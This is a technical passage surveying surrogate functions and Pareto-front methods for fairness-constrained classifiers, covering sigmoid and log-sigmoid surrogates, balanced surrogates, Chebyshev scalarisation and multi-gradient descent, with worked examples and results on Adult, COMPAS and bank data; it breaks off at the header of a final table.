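Yao and colleagues use the term "large-margin points" for people whose scores are unusually far from the decision boundary. These people are the easiest to classify, but they cause the largest errors in a linear surrogate. With a sigmoid surrogate, the error is never more than 0.5, and it shrinks as the score moves away from the boundary.

To see how common such people are, Yao and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the three datasets, with and without a covariance limit of zero. They treated the outliers in a box plot of the scores as large-margin points. These made up 7.61% of people in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS and 0.82% in the bank data, and almost all of them received a positive decision. Most other people were close to the decision boundary.

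One person with extreme feature values can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model trained with a linear surrogate. In *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) trained a logistic regression with this surrogate on synthetic data with two features, and it had an accuracy of 0.74 and a gap of 0.03. They then added one person from group b with a value of 1,000 on both features, whom the unconstrained model already classified correctly. The linear method's accuracy fell to 0.53 while its gap stayed at 0.03, and the unconstrained model did not change.

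Large-margin points also make the surrogate's value unstable from one sample to the next. Yao and colleagues note that a surrogate between 0 and 1 keeps D_φ between −1 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1. That limit is too loose to be very useful, but accounting for sample size gives a tighter one. For a fixed model and a group of 1,000 people, the average of a surrogate between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.016. By contrast, if one person in 1,000 has a score of 100 and everyone else has a score near zero, the average score has a standard deviation of about 0.10.

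### The general sigmoid and its bound

The general sigmoid is σ(wt), where w > 0 sets the steepness. It is the ordinary sigmoid when w = 1 and approaches the step function as w grows. Yao and colleagues consider models in which everyone's score is far enough from zero that the surrogate is within γ of the decision (0 or 1). They prove that if D_φ is between −ε and ε, the true gap is at most ½ε + γ.

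This limit is too low for a sigmoid, which ranges from 0 to 1, because the proof assumes a surrogate that passes through the origin and ranges from −1 to 1. With w = 5, the eight applicants have ε = 0.490 and γ = 0.007, so the formula gives 0.252, about half the true gap. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis adapt the theorem to surrogates between 0 and 1 in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*. Their limit is ε + γ, or 0.497 here, which is still slightly too low because their proof drops a factor of 2 when it rescales the surrogate.

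The correct limit is ε + 2γ, which is 0.503 for the eight applicants. This follows from the decomposition because the average error in each group is between −γ and γ, so the two averages can differ by at most 2γ.

Few real models keep everyone away from the boundary, so a second theorem by Yao and colleagues allows k exceptions, each adding ½(1/n_a + 1/n_b) to the limit. With 1,000 people in each group, 50 exceptions add 0.05. Yao and colleagues conclude that dealing with large-margin points reduces k, but for a sigmoid the exceptions are the people near the threshold. With w = 5 and γ = 0.01, anyone with a score between −0.92 and 0.92 is an exception. Since most people in the three datasets were close to the boundary, the guarantee may be weak unless w is large.

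### Balanced surrogates

Yao and colleagues also propose correcting the surrogate during training. Their balanced surrogate method multiplies φ by a factor κ in group b only, and chooses κ so that the surrogate's value equals the true difference for the current model:

κ = (average of φ in group a − D) / (average of φ in group b).

For the eight applicants and the ordinary sigmoid, this is (0.56 − 0.50)/0.44, or about 0.14. The algorithm has four steps:

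1. Train a classifier without a fairness penalty.
2. Starting from that classifier, train with the penalty and the current κ.
3. Count the new model's decisions and compute κ again. The next value is 90% of this result plus 10% of the previous κ, which prevents large swings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until κ changes by no more than 0.01 or the algorithm reaches a maximum number of rounds.

If κ becomes zero or negative, the algorithm sets it to 1 and stops, which restores the original surrogate. The formula also fails when the average of φ in group b is zero, as it is for the eight applicants with the linear surrogate.

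The correction makes the surrogate's value match the fairness measure for one model, but it does not correct the slope. With κ = 0.14, the penalty on group b's scores is only 14% as strong as before. The next round of training also changes the decisions, so the value may no longer match.

### Results on three datasets

Yao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 70% of each dataset, validated on 5% and tested on 25%. They chose w from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to fairness on the validation data. The table shows the demographic parity gap on test data with its standard deviation, followed by accuracy. The hinge surrogate is max(0, 1 + t). The log-sigmoid surrogate is log(1 + e^t), which is smooth, close to zero for very negative scores and almost linear for large positive ones.

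| Surrogate | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 ± 0.018 / 0.838 | 0.192 ± 0.003 / 0.910 | 0.281 ± 0.035 / 0.666 |
| Linear | 0.060 ± 0.020 / 0.810 | 0.037 ± 0.041 / 0.892 | 0.039 ± 0.022 / 0.636 |
| Hinge | 0.051 ± 0.025 / 0.808 | 0.035 ± 0.037 / 0.891 | 0.033 ± 0.021 / 0.625 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 ± 0.025 / 0.808 | 0.043 ± 0.038 / 0.894 | 0.039 ± 0.021 / 0.629 |
| Sigmoid | 0.033 ± 0.011 / 0.802 | 0.021 ± 0.044 / 0.889 | 0.034 ± 0.013 / 0.629 |
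| General sigmoid | 0.029 ± 0.010 / 0.805 | 0.014 ± 0.031 / 0.889 | 0.030 ± 0.018 / 0.627 |
| Balanced linear | 0.053 ± 0.010 / 0.815 | 0.032 ± 0.039 / 0.891 | 0.035 ± 0.013 / 0.626 |
| Balanced general sigmoid | 0.037 ± 0.016 / 0.803 | 0.013 ± 0.027 / 0.889 | 0.029 ± 0.016 / 0.626 |

The clearest improvement is on Adult, where the gap with the general sigmoid was half that with the linear surrogate, and accuracy was half a percentage point lower. On the other two datasets, the differences between surrogates are smaller than the standard deviations. Most of the improvement on Adult came from using a bounded function, since the ordinary sigmoid did nearly as well as the general one. The general sigmoid also had an advantage because its candidate values of w included 1, which gives the ordinary sigmoid.

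The evidence on stability is mixed. On every dataset, the gap varied less with the general sigmoid than with any of the three unbounded surrogates, but on COMPAS it varied least with the ordinary sigmoid. On the bank data, the general sigmoid's average gap was 0.014, with a standard deviation of 0.031. A gap cannot be negative, so at least one run must have had a gap much larger than the average.

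Balancing reduced the average gap in eight of the nine combinations of an unbounded surrogate and a dataset, and made no difference in the ninth. With the two sigmoids, it reduced the gap in three cases and increased it in three. Yao and colleagues explain the sigmoid results as a form of overfitting. Once the surrogate is close to the decisions, matching the training sample more closely may not make the model fairer on new people.

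They also tried making the groups equal in size, either by removing people from the larger group or by duplicating people from the smaller one. In the bank data, where one group is about 20 times the size of the other, they added only one extra copy of the smaller group. The more balanced training sets gave fairer models, sometimes with lower accuracy.

### A steeper curve has less slope

The example with eight applicants shows why nobody chooses a very large w. The table gives the value of D_φ under the general sigmoid and the sigmoid's slope at two scores.

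| w | D_φ (true gap 0.50) | Slope at score 1 | Slope at score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.000002 | 4.00 |

At w = 5 the surrogate is nearly exact, but its slope at a score of 1 has fallen from about 0.20 to 0.03. At w = 16 it is exact to two decimal places, but a fairness penalty would have almost no effect on any of the eight scores, since none is close to zero. The indicator itself has nearly the same problem. The surrogate is now steep only in a narrow band around the threshold, so the penalty can only affect scores in that band.

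Concentrating the slope there can also be useful, because these are the people whose decisions are easiest to change. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) makes this argument for models whose score is a probability p and whose threshold is ½. Its surrogate is σ((p − ½)/τ), where a smaller τ makes the curve steeper. If the density of scores in each group is at most L within a distance δ of the threshold, the surrogate-fairness gap is at most

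4Lτ log 2 + 2e^(−δ/τ).

With L = 1, δ = 0.2 and τ = 0.02, this is about 0.056. The condition is easier to meet than the one in Yao and colleagues' first theorem, because it lets people be close to the threshold as long as they are not too densely packed there.

The same paper proves that comparing average probabilities can miss almost the entire gap. If everyone in group a has a probability of 0.51 and everyone in group b has 0.49, the averages differ by 0.02, but the bank approves all of group a and none of group b. The ordinary sigmoid has the same problem, because applying it to a logistic regression's score gives the predicted probability.

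An experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* supports using the steeper sigmoid. Its method penalises differences in equal opportunity across many small subgroups, giving more weight to differences that are unlikely to be sampling noise. On the Adult dataset, with 228 subgroups, replacing the steep sigmoid with raw probabilities raised the log loss by about 0.14 at the same level of unfairness.

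### Three other designs

Other researchers have replaced the indicator with different functions. The table shows the results of applying three of them to the eight applicants. The smoothed step has an additional parameter, μ, set here to 0.01.

| Surrogate | Value (true gap 0.50) | Slope at score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid sum | 1.88 | 1.05 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, c = 3 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Smoothed step | 0.49 | 0.01 |

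Bendekgey and Sudderth's log-sigmoid surrogate starts from the identity that Wu and colleagues used to write the difference as a sum. It replaces the indicator for each approval with log(1 + e^t)/log 2 and the indicator for each refusal with log(1 + e^−t)/log 2. Each function is at least as large as the indicator it replaces, so the surrogate is never below the true difference.

This guarantee means the surrogate can be much larger than the true difference. If the two groups have identical scores, the true difference is zero, but the surrogate is at least 1. A model could bring the surrogate close to zero only by giving group b higher scores than group a. Bendekgey and Sudderth therefore try different penalty weights λ and check each model's true gap, rather than fixing a limit on the surrogate in advance.

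They also show that the ordinary sigmoid has a guarantee of this kind, because 2σ(t) is never below the indicator. The true difference is therefore at most 2D_φ + 1, which is zero or less only if D_φ is −0.5 or lower.

Bendekgey and Sudderth's third surrogate, the log-sigmoid difference, changes how much each person counts in the logistic loss. Suppose the groups are equally large, the model favours group a, and λ = 0.1. People in group a with a negative label and people in group b with a positive label then have a weight of 1.2, and everyone else has a weight of 0.8. This increases the penalty for wrongly approving someone in group a or wrongly refusing someone in group b. The problem stays convex for logistic regression as long as no weight is negative, but Bendekgey and Sudderth acknowledge that the guarantees are weaker than for the sum.

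In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh and colleagues use a hyperbolic tangent surrogate, tanh(c · max(0, t)). They prove that it converges to the indicator at every score as c grows, but give no bound on the gap for a particular c. They chose c = 3 experimentally, and note that a larger c makes the approximation more accurate but the gradient worse behaved.

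The function is zero for every refused applicant, so its slope there is also zero, and it cannot directly raise the score of someone in group b who just missed approval. It is also inaccurate just above the threshold, where an approved applicant with a score of 0.1 counts as 0.29.

Padh and colleagues used it to train a small neural network on four of the datasets from the SearchFair experiments, with the same training sizes. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.20 to 0.04 while the error rate stayed at 0.32. SearchFair had reached a similar gap only with a much higher error rate. On Adult, the new method left a gap of 0.09 with an error rate of 0.18, whereas SearchFair had removed the gap at a higher error rate. The comparison does not isolate the surrogate's effect, because the model type and training algorithm also differed.

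**Smoothed step.** Khatti and colleagues begin with a ramp that is 0 below −½, rises in a straight line and is 1 above ½. They write it in terms of max(t, 0) and round off the corners by replacing that function with

½(t + √(t² + μ)).

A smaller μ gives sharper corners. They also multiply the score by a factor α, which plays the same role as w.

The method imposes a hard constraint instead of adding a penalty. The surrogate approval rate in each group must be at least δ times the rate in the other. The method uses sequential quadratic programming, which at each step approximates the loss with a quadratic function and the constraints with linear ones, then solves that simpler problem to decide how to change the parameters.

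With α = 50, the ratio of actual approval rates closely matched the chosen δ for both the smoothed step and the sigmoid. The poor results for the sigmoid without scaling therefore came from its shallow slope at the threshold. On Adult, a network constrained to δ = 0.8 had a training accuracy of 81.4%. When Khatti and colleagues added a second fairness constraint, accuracy fell to 75.7%, barely above what a constant prediction would achieve.

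They found that steeper curves did not make training harder, which seems to contradict the warning about vanishing slopes. The units may partly explain this. Their network outputs a probability, which changes only a quarter as fast as the underlying score near a threshold of ½, so α = 50 corresponds to w of about 12.5. With 26,048 people in the training data, some are also likely to be close to the threshold at any point in training. And a hard constraint can force a large change in the parameters even when the slope is small, whereas the effect of a penalty shrinks with the slope.

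### Degenerate solutions in deep networks

An unbounded surrogate can also leave training without a solution. Bendekgey and Sudderth analyse objectives that add λ times the signed difference D_φ to the loss, as SearchFair does. They prove that for many unbounded surrogates, the objective has no minimum when λ exceeds a critical value.

For example, suppose that 5% of group a and 3% of group b work in a certain occupation, and that 1% of all applicants work in it and have a positive label. A linear model can lower the weight on this occupation without limit. Once the weight is very negative, lowering it by another 1 reduces the difference between the mean scores by 0.02 and raises the average logistic loss by about 0.01. If λ is above 0.5, lowering the weight further always improves the objective, so the weight goes to minus infinity.

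On the Adult dataset, the critical λ for the protective service job indicator is about 0.066. Above this value, the average log-likelihood gets much worse, but accuracy barely drops because only 4% of the people in the data have such a job.

Deep networks are more vulnerable because they learn their own features. A network can learn a feature that makes the critical λ very small and use it to reduce the objective without changing the true gap much. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained an image network from random starting weights to recognise smiles in CelebA, the linear surrogate degenerated almost immediately, and its average log-likelihood was 1,000 times worse than the competing methods'. The problem was milder in pre-trained networks for another face dataset and for Yelp reviews.

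This result also limits SearchFair, which needs two values of λ, one favouring each group. With a degenerate surrogate, the search may never find the second. The sigmoid cannot degenerate because it levels off at both ends, so D_φ cannot fall below −1. The log-sigmoid sum cannot degenerate either, since it is never below the true difference. For the log-sigmoid difference, the theory rules out degeneration only for small λ, but it did not occur in any of the experiments.

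### What nonconvexity costs

A sigmoid curves upwards below the threshold and downwards above it. Adding it to the convex loss of a logistic regression generally makes the problem nonconvex, so training may stop at a local optimum. In large image and text tasks, the sigmoid was slightly less accurate than the other surrogates that Bendekgey and Sudderth proposed, and they suspect that additional local optima are the cause.

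Tuning also becomes less predictable. When Khatti and colleagues used a penalty instead of a constraint on a law school dataset, a heavier penalty did not always produce a fairer model. Their hard constraints avoided this problem but took longer. Training runs on the Adult dataset averaged 380 minutes on a laptop with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance constraint. Khatti and colleagues argue that the method still saves time overall because users don't have to try many penalty weights.

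Requiring a convex problem can reduce accuracy on complex data. SearchFair has this requirement, so Bendekgey and Sudderth could apply it to face images only with a kernel model, which was much less accurate than their deep networks. A deep network's loss is nonconvex with any surrogate, so using a bounded surrogate loses the guarantee of a global optimum only in convex models such as logistic regression.

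## Computing a whole front for income and recidivism data

Liu and Vicente search for the whole front in a single run instead of training one model for each trade-off weight or limit. Their two objectives are the logistic loss and the squared covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score. On the Adult data, they found models with almost no demographic parity gap and only slightly lower accuracy. On COMPAS, the groups' error rates still differed clearly when the covariance was zero.

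### A step that lowers both objectives

Suppose the parameters move by −ηd, where d is a direction and η is a small step size. An objective with gradient g then changes by about −η(g · d), where g · d is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries). The step lowers both objectives if d has a positive inner product with each gradient.

For example, take a model with two parameters, where the gradient of the loss is (2, 0) and the gradient of unfairness is (−1, 1). Three possible directions have these effects:

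| Direction | Change in loss | Change in unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss, (2, 0) | −4η | +2η |
| Sum of the gradients, (1, 1) | −2η | 0 |
| Shortest mixture, (0.2, 0.6) | −0.4η | −0.4η |

The multi-gradient method uses the last of these. A mixture of the two gradients is α(2, 0) + (1 − α)(−1, 1), with α between 0 and 1, which equals (3α − 1, 1 − α). Its squared length is 10α² − 8α + 2. This is smallest at α = 0.4, which gives (0.2, 0.6). For any two gradients g₁ and g₂, the best α is

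(g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²,

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range.

The shortest mixture is the point closest to the origin on the line segment between the two gradients. Moving along the segment towards either gradient cannot make the vector shorter, so its inner product with each gradient is at least its own squared length. In the example, both inner products are 0.4, and the squared length is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If the shortest mixture is not zero, both inner products are positive, so a small enough step against it lowers both objectives.

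The mixture is zero when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or when one of them is zero. Such a point is Pareto stationary. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) restates the standard result that every Pareto optimal model is stationary, but the reverse holds only under extra conditions. If the objectives are convex, a stationary model is at least weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model beats it on both objectives, though another may match it on one and beat it on the other.

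The gradient of the squared covariance is twice the covariance times the gradient of the covariance, so it is zero whenever the covariance is zero. Every model with zero covariance is therefore stationary, however inaccurate it is. Steps also become very small near such a model, because the shortest mixture of the two gradients can't be longer than the shorter one.

### From one model to a list

Liu and Vicente estimate each gradient from a random batch of people, as ordinary stochastic training does. They had proved in earlier work that this version converges to a nondominated point as fast as stochastic gradient descent converges to a minimum, for convex and strongly convex objectives. It still produces only one model, so the Pareto-front version keeps a list:

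1. Start with five random settings of the parameters.
2. Add slightly perturbed copies of each setting to the list.
3. Make several short runs of multi-gradient steps from every setting, and add the endpoints. The runs end in different places because they use different batches.
4. Remove every model that another model on the list dominates, and thin out regions where the points are crowded.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list has more than 1,500 models or any one sequence of steps exceeds 1,000.

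The variety in the list comes from the starting points, the perturbations and the noise in the batches. The algorithm does not steer the search towards parts of the front missing from the list. Liu and Vicente acknowledge that they know of no result showing that, under reasonable assumptions, such an algorithm converges to the whole front.

A list is convenient when data arrives over time. In a preliminary test, Liu and Vicente split the Adult data into batches of 2,000 people and used part of the current front as the starting list for each new batch. The successive fronts approached the front for the full dataset.

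### Results on Adult

Liu and Vicente kept the 45,222 people with no missing values. Among them, 31.3% of the men and 11.4% of the women earned more than $50,000. They trained attribute-blind logistic regressions on 60% of the data and reported the fronts on a separate 30%. Going from the most accurate model to one with almost no demographic parity gap between men and women lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. In the SearchFair experiments, removing the gap with a linear model had lowered accuracy by about five points, although those models had less training data.

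The demographic parity gap rose with the covariance along the front, so the covariance was a good proxy here. When Liu and Vicente repeated the experiment with equal numbers of men and women, the trade-off was no weaker, so it did not come from women being a minority in the data.

For race, which has five categories in this dataset, they computed a squared covariance for each category and minimised a smooth approximation of the largest. The most accurate models gave fewer positive predictions to the American Indian, Black and "other" groups. The relationship between the surrogate and the gap was noisier than for sex, perhaps partly because two of the groups had fewer than 450 people.

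The same algorithm can handle three objectives. When Liu and Vicente minimised the loss along with the surrogates for sex and race, they found no conflict between the two fairness objectives on Adult. Conflict was unlikely at the fair end of the front, because when a model gives everyone the same score, the scores have no covariance with either attribute.

### Comparing two fronts

Liu and Vicente compared their algorithm with the ε-constraint method of Zafar and colleagues. They ran that method with evenly spaced limits on the covariance, from zero to a bound taken from the unconstrained model. Before the comparison, they removed the dominated points, which made up between 70% and 80% of the method's results. An exact solver should not produce so many dominated points on a convex problem, so numerical error is a likely cause. When the limits are close together, a solver that stops slightly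 early can return a model that is worse on both objectives than the model for a neighbouring limit.

Comparing fronts is harder than comparing models, because one front may contain better points while the other covers a wider range. Liu and Vicente used four measures:

- Purity: pool the points from both methods and discard the dominated ones. A method's purity is the share of its own points that remain.
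- Largest hole: the biggest distance between neighbouring points on any objective.
- Evenness: how much the distances between neighbouring points vary.
- Hypervolume: the area that the front dominates, up to a chosen reference point that is bad on both objectives.

Hypervolume combines quality and coverage. Three models with errors and gaps of (0.15, 0.20), (0.17, 0.10) and (0.22, 0.02) together dominate an area of 0.0154 relative to a reference point of (0.25, 0.25). Removing the middle model reduces this area to 0.0104, while adding a dominated model does not change it.

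The choice of reference point can change which model has the larger hypervolume. With (0.25, 0.25), the fairest of these models has a hypervolume of 0.0069 on its own, and the most accurate has 0.0050. Raising the reference gap from 0.25 to 0.50 changes these values to 0.0144 and 0.0300, which reverses the order. Purity has a different weakness, because a method that finds only one model gets a perfect score if that model is undominated.

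The comparison used 40 datasets from only two sources. Twenty were random draws from one synthetic distribution, and the other 20 came from Adult, half with sex and half with race as the sensitive attribute. The ε-constraint method had slightly better purity, but the new algorithm's fronts had smaller holes, more even spacing and generally a larger hypervolume. The new algorithm also needed less computing time and fewer gradient evaluations per undominated model.

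The older method's better purity makes sense, because a solver designed for a convex problem can get closer to the exact optimum than noisy gradient steps can. Liu and Vicente note that where the older method's fronts were better, theirs were close behind. The main advantage of the new algorithm is therefore coverage. But all four measures compare the fronts by logistic loss and covariance, so they don't show which method gives the better range of actual decisions.

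### Zero covariance on COMPAS

The difference between surrogates and decisions was larger on COMPAS. Liu and Vicente used data on 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants and made "did not reoffend" the positive label, so a false negative is someone who did not reoffend but was predicted to. To equalise the false negative rates, they used the covariance between race and a quantity equal to min(0, f(x)) for people with a positive label and zero for everyone else. The square of this covariance is nonconvex, and the ε-constraint method did not produce any reasonable trade-offs.

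The most accurate model had a false negative rate of 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.175 for white defendants. At zero covariance, the rates were 0.28 and 0.23. Reducing the surrogate to zero still left a gap of 5 percentage points, down from 17.5, on the same data that Liu and Vicente used for training.

They suggest that the sample may have been too small to approximate the covariance well. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the covariance and the error rates describe the same people. The formula itself provides a better explanation. Only people who did not reoffend contribute to it, but it compares averages over everyone in each group. Zero covariance therefore makes this product equal across groups:

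(share of the group that did not reoffend) × (average shortfall among those people).

The shortfall is how far a misclassified person's score lies below zero, and it is zero for people the model classifies correctly. In this dataset, 48% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants did not reoffend. For the product of this share and the average shortfall to be equal in both groups, the average shortfall must be about 1.28 times as large for Black defendants as for white defendants. The two false negative rates are 0.28 and 0.23, a ratio of 1.22.

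Computing the averages only over people who did not reoffend would correct this part of the error, but the surrogate would still measure the size of the shortfalls rather than the number of mistakes.

A front in terms of surrogates is thus not a front in terms of the target measure. One can partly correct for this by computing the error rate and the true gap for every model on the final list and again removing the dominated ones. But the algorithm may already have discarded a model with a larger covariance and a smaller true gap, and the second check can't recover it.

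### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot find

Training with many values of λ also gives many models, but some undominated models don't minimise the weighted sum for any λ. Suppose a bank can choose between three models. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Error | Gap | Sum, λ = 0.2 | Sum, λ = 0.39 | Sum, λ = 0.6 | Largest weighted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.190 | 0.228 | 0.270 | 0.18 |
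| Middle | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.220 | 0.239 | 0.260 | 0.10 |
| Fairest | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.224 | 0.228 | 0.232 | 0.14 |

No model dominates another. The middle model has a lower sum than the most accurate one only if λ is above 0.5, and a lower sum than the fairest one only if λ is below 0.25. No λ meets both conditions, so the middle model never has the lowest sum. As λ increases past about 0.39, the minimum jumps from the most accurate model to the fairest.

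On a graph of error against gap, the middle model lies above the straight line between the other two. Minimising a weighted sum of error and gap can only find points where a straight line touches the front from below, so it misses any part of the front that bulges away from the origin. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that this affects most methods that enforce fairness during training, because they minimise error plus λ times a measure of unfairness.

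They propose Chebyshev scalarisation instead. It first finds the best value that any model achieves on each objective, here an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.02. It then minimises

max{w₁ (error − 0.15), w₂ (gap − 0.02)},

so only the objective with the larger weighted excess counts. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, this gives the values in the last column of the table, and the middle model wins. Some choice of weights can produce any Pareto optimal model in this way, whatever the shape of the front. An ε-constraint can also select the middle model, for example with a limit of 0.15 on the gap.

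Chebyshev scalarisation may also select a dominated model, because it scores each model only by its larger excess. A fourth model with an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.11 would get the same score, 0.10, as the middle model, which dominates it.

A weighted sum has this problem only with some fronts. If both objectives are convex functions of the parameters, as they are for Liu and Vicente's linear models on Adult, averaging the parameters of any two models gives a new model whose value on each objective is no higher than the average of the original two. The front then has no bulge of the kind a weighted sum misses, although Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, state that a front may fail to be convex even when all the objectives are convex. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, the COMPAS objective, or fronts in terms of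 actual decisions.

Kamani and colleagues propose a gradient method that first reaches the front and then traces it to points with other trade-offs. They say it needs no relaxation of the objectives, but for equal opportunity it compares the groups' average losses among people with a positive label, which is another surrogate. The method also requires one objective for each pair of groups, so the five racial categories in Adult would give ten fairness objectives besides the loss.

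### Chebyshev scalarisation in practice

Wei and Niethammer tested their method with neural networks on the Adult income data, using sex and race separately, and on recidivism data, using race. They measured fairness by estimating the sensitive attribute's causal effect on the predicted probability, giving the most weight to people whose other features are about equally common in both groups. For each task, they trained one network for each of 15 weightings of accuracy against fairness on each of 100 random splits of the data, or 1,500 networks in total.

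They compared these with 1,500 networks trained against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's output. On Adult, the best version of the Chebyshev method produced 44 undominated networks with sex as the sensitive attribute and 33 with race. On the recidivism data, it produced 89. The adversarial method produced 13, 9 and 27, respectively.

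The experiment doesn't show that the Chebyshev formula caused the improvement. The Chebyshev method was trained to reduce the causal measure used to compare the fronts, but the adversarial method was not. A fair test would have compared the Chebyshev formula with a weighted sum of the same two objectives. The fronts also combine results from 100 different test sets, so some networks may have reached the front because their test set was easy.

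Even with the better method, at least 94% of the networks in each task were dominated, which Wei and Niethammer attribute mainly to imperfect optimisation of deep networks. They also found that many different weights gave nearly identical models, and that evenly spaced weights tended to produce clusters on the front, so they spaced the weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They note that choosing good weights without knowing the front's shape is an open problem.

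### Choosing between two models at random

The bank in the example could do better than the middle model without training anything new. For each applicant, it could use the most accurate model with probability 0.4 and the fairest one with probability 0.6. The expected error is

0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.192,

and the expected gap is at most

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.092.

Both are lower than the middle model's 0.20 and 0.10.

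This works for any two models. Each group's approval rate under the random choice is the weighted average of its rates under the two models, and so is the difference between the groups. If both models approve the same group more often, the gap is the weighted average of their gaps. If they approve different groups more often, the differences partly cancel and the gap is smaller than that average. The same reasoning applies to equal opportunity and accuracy parity, which also compare rates.

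Every point on the line between two achievable pairs is therefore achievable, or some random choice does at least as well on both objectives. This means that a front that allows randomised classifiers is convex and can't bulge away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum of the objectives can find the corners of this front, and random choices between neighbouring corners give the points between them. In the example, the corners are the most accurate and the fairest models.

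The drawback is that two identical applicants may receive different decisions by chance. A lender might find this hard to defend to the applicant it refuses, even if the groups' rates are closer together. If decisions must be deterministic, the front may still be nonconvex, and methods such as Chebyshev scalarisation remain useful. The averaging applies to rates computed from decisions, and doesn't guarantee anything about the logistic loss or the covariance of a single model.

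### Newer gradient methods and the weighted sum

Recent work has extended multi-gradient descent to deep networks and explained why many of its variants converge, but it has not shown that these methods beat a well-tuned weighted sum at fair classification. The comparisons omit the weighted sum, don't report tuning its weights, or show that it does about as well.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, address the noise in the fairness gradient. A small batch may contain nobody from a small group. One of their datasets, for detecting toxic comments, has 19,060 training examples, of which only 183 are in the Asian subgroup and have a positive label. A random batch of 128 would contain none of these about 29% of the time. Their method therefore replaces each gradient with a moving average:

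new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current gradient.

With β = 0.8, the current batch contributes 20% and earlier batches contribute the rest. When it computes the shortest mixture, the method also ignores the gradient entries of parameters close to zero, which are mostly noise in a large network.

The user controls the trade-off by choosing a target ratio between the fairness loss and the classification loss. Training first reduces whichever loss is too high for that ratio. Once the ratio is close to the target, training reduces both losses at the same time, along with a third objective that measures the remaining distance from the target. A related approach trains a single network that outputs a model for any chosen trade-off.

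The extra control was useful because ordinary multi-gradient descent ended up with nearly the same trade-off from each of the several starting points Du and colleagues tried. But β also affects the trade-off. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.88 for the fairness gradient alone lowered the fairness loss and raised the classification loss. This is probably because averaging cancels noise, which shortens the gradient, and the shortest mixture gives more weight to shorter gradients.

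Du and colleagues report a hypervolume of 0.73 on the toxicity data, compared with 0.53 for a weighted sum. On a second dataset, for predicting a person's medical occupation from a biography, the values were 0.54 and 0.29. They computed these values from the losses, with a reference point they chose to favour fairness.

The decisions on the occupation data show a different pattern. The table lists test accuracy in percent, then unfairness, measured as the sum of the distances between each group's true and false positive rates and the overall rates. The ratios in the first column give fairness more weight from top to bottom.

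| Fairness loss : classification loss | Weighted sum | Controllable method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 91.23 / 9.32 | 88.02 / 7.85 |
| 3 : 2 | 91.20 / 8.90 | 86.97 / 7.75 |
| 1 : 1 | 91.09 / 8.68 | 85.31 / 7.84 |
| 2 : 3 | 90.94 / 7.89 | 83.44 / 7.47 |
| 1 : 2 | 90.82 / 7.57 | 81.04 / 6.95 |
| 1 : 3 | 90.63 / 7.38 | 75.78 / 4.25 |

The last weighted-sum model is more accurate and fairer than the first four models from the controllable method. Only the last two controllable models are fairer than it, and they are 10 and 15 percentage points less accurate. Trying more values of λ might have extended the weighted sum's range as well.

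The controllable method did better on the toxicity data. Four of its six models were fairer than any usable weighted-sum model, though their accuracy was between 70% and 72%, compared with about 74% for the usable weighted-sum models. The weighted sum produced no models between those and its fairest one, which was almost useless at 51% accuracy. The front may be nonconvex, or the two tested values of λ may have been too far apart.

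Hu and colleagues prove that update directions lead to a Pareto stationary point if each is a mixture of the gradients and has a nonnegative inner product with every gradient. With smooth objectives and a suitable step size, the length of the shortest mixture then falls at a rate of at least 1/√T over T steps. The proof uses the fact that every such step lowers the sum of the objectives. In the earlier example, the direction (0.2, 0.6) lowers the sum by about 0.8η.

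The result covers many published methods and allows switching between them during training. It assumes exact gradients, so it does not cover the noisy batches that Du and colleagues studied. Ordinary gradient descent on a weighted sum also converges to a stationary point at the same rate, because the sum is a single function. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer the newer methods.

A model at a stationary point can also be poor. Hu and colleagues trained networks on Adult with three objectives: the classification loss and smooth versions of the two gaps that make up equalised odds. Multi-gradient descent converged to a stationary point with an accuracy of 75.7% and an equal opportunity gap of 61 percentage points. Predicting a low income for everyone would be about as accurate and would have no gap. The best of the other methods reached 79.0% accuracy with a gap of 54 points. The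 experiment was meant to check the theory, not to rank methods, and had no weighted-sum baseline.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, did include a weighted sum. Their task was not classification but predicting how much patients would benefit from care and then allocating a limited budget. The three objectives were regret (the loss in allocation quality due to wrong predictions), the difference in prediction error between Black and other patients, and overall prediction error.

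The experiments compared fixed weights with several rules that change the weights during training. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with another, then adds the results. For example, it combines the gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1) into (1, 2). Nash-MTL chooses the update direction by solving a bargaining problem between the objectives. The table lists regret, difference between groups and prediction error, in that order. Lower is better for all three.

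| Method | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
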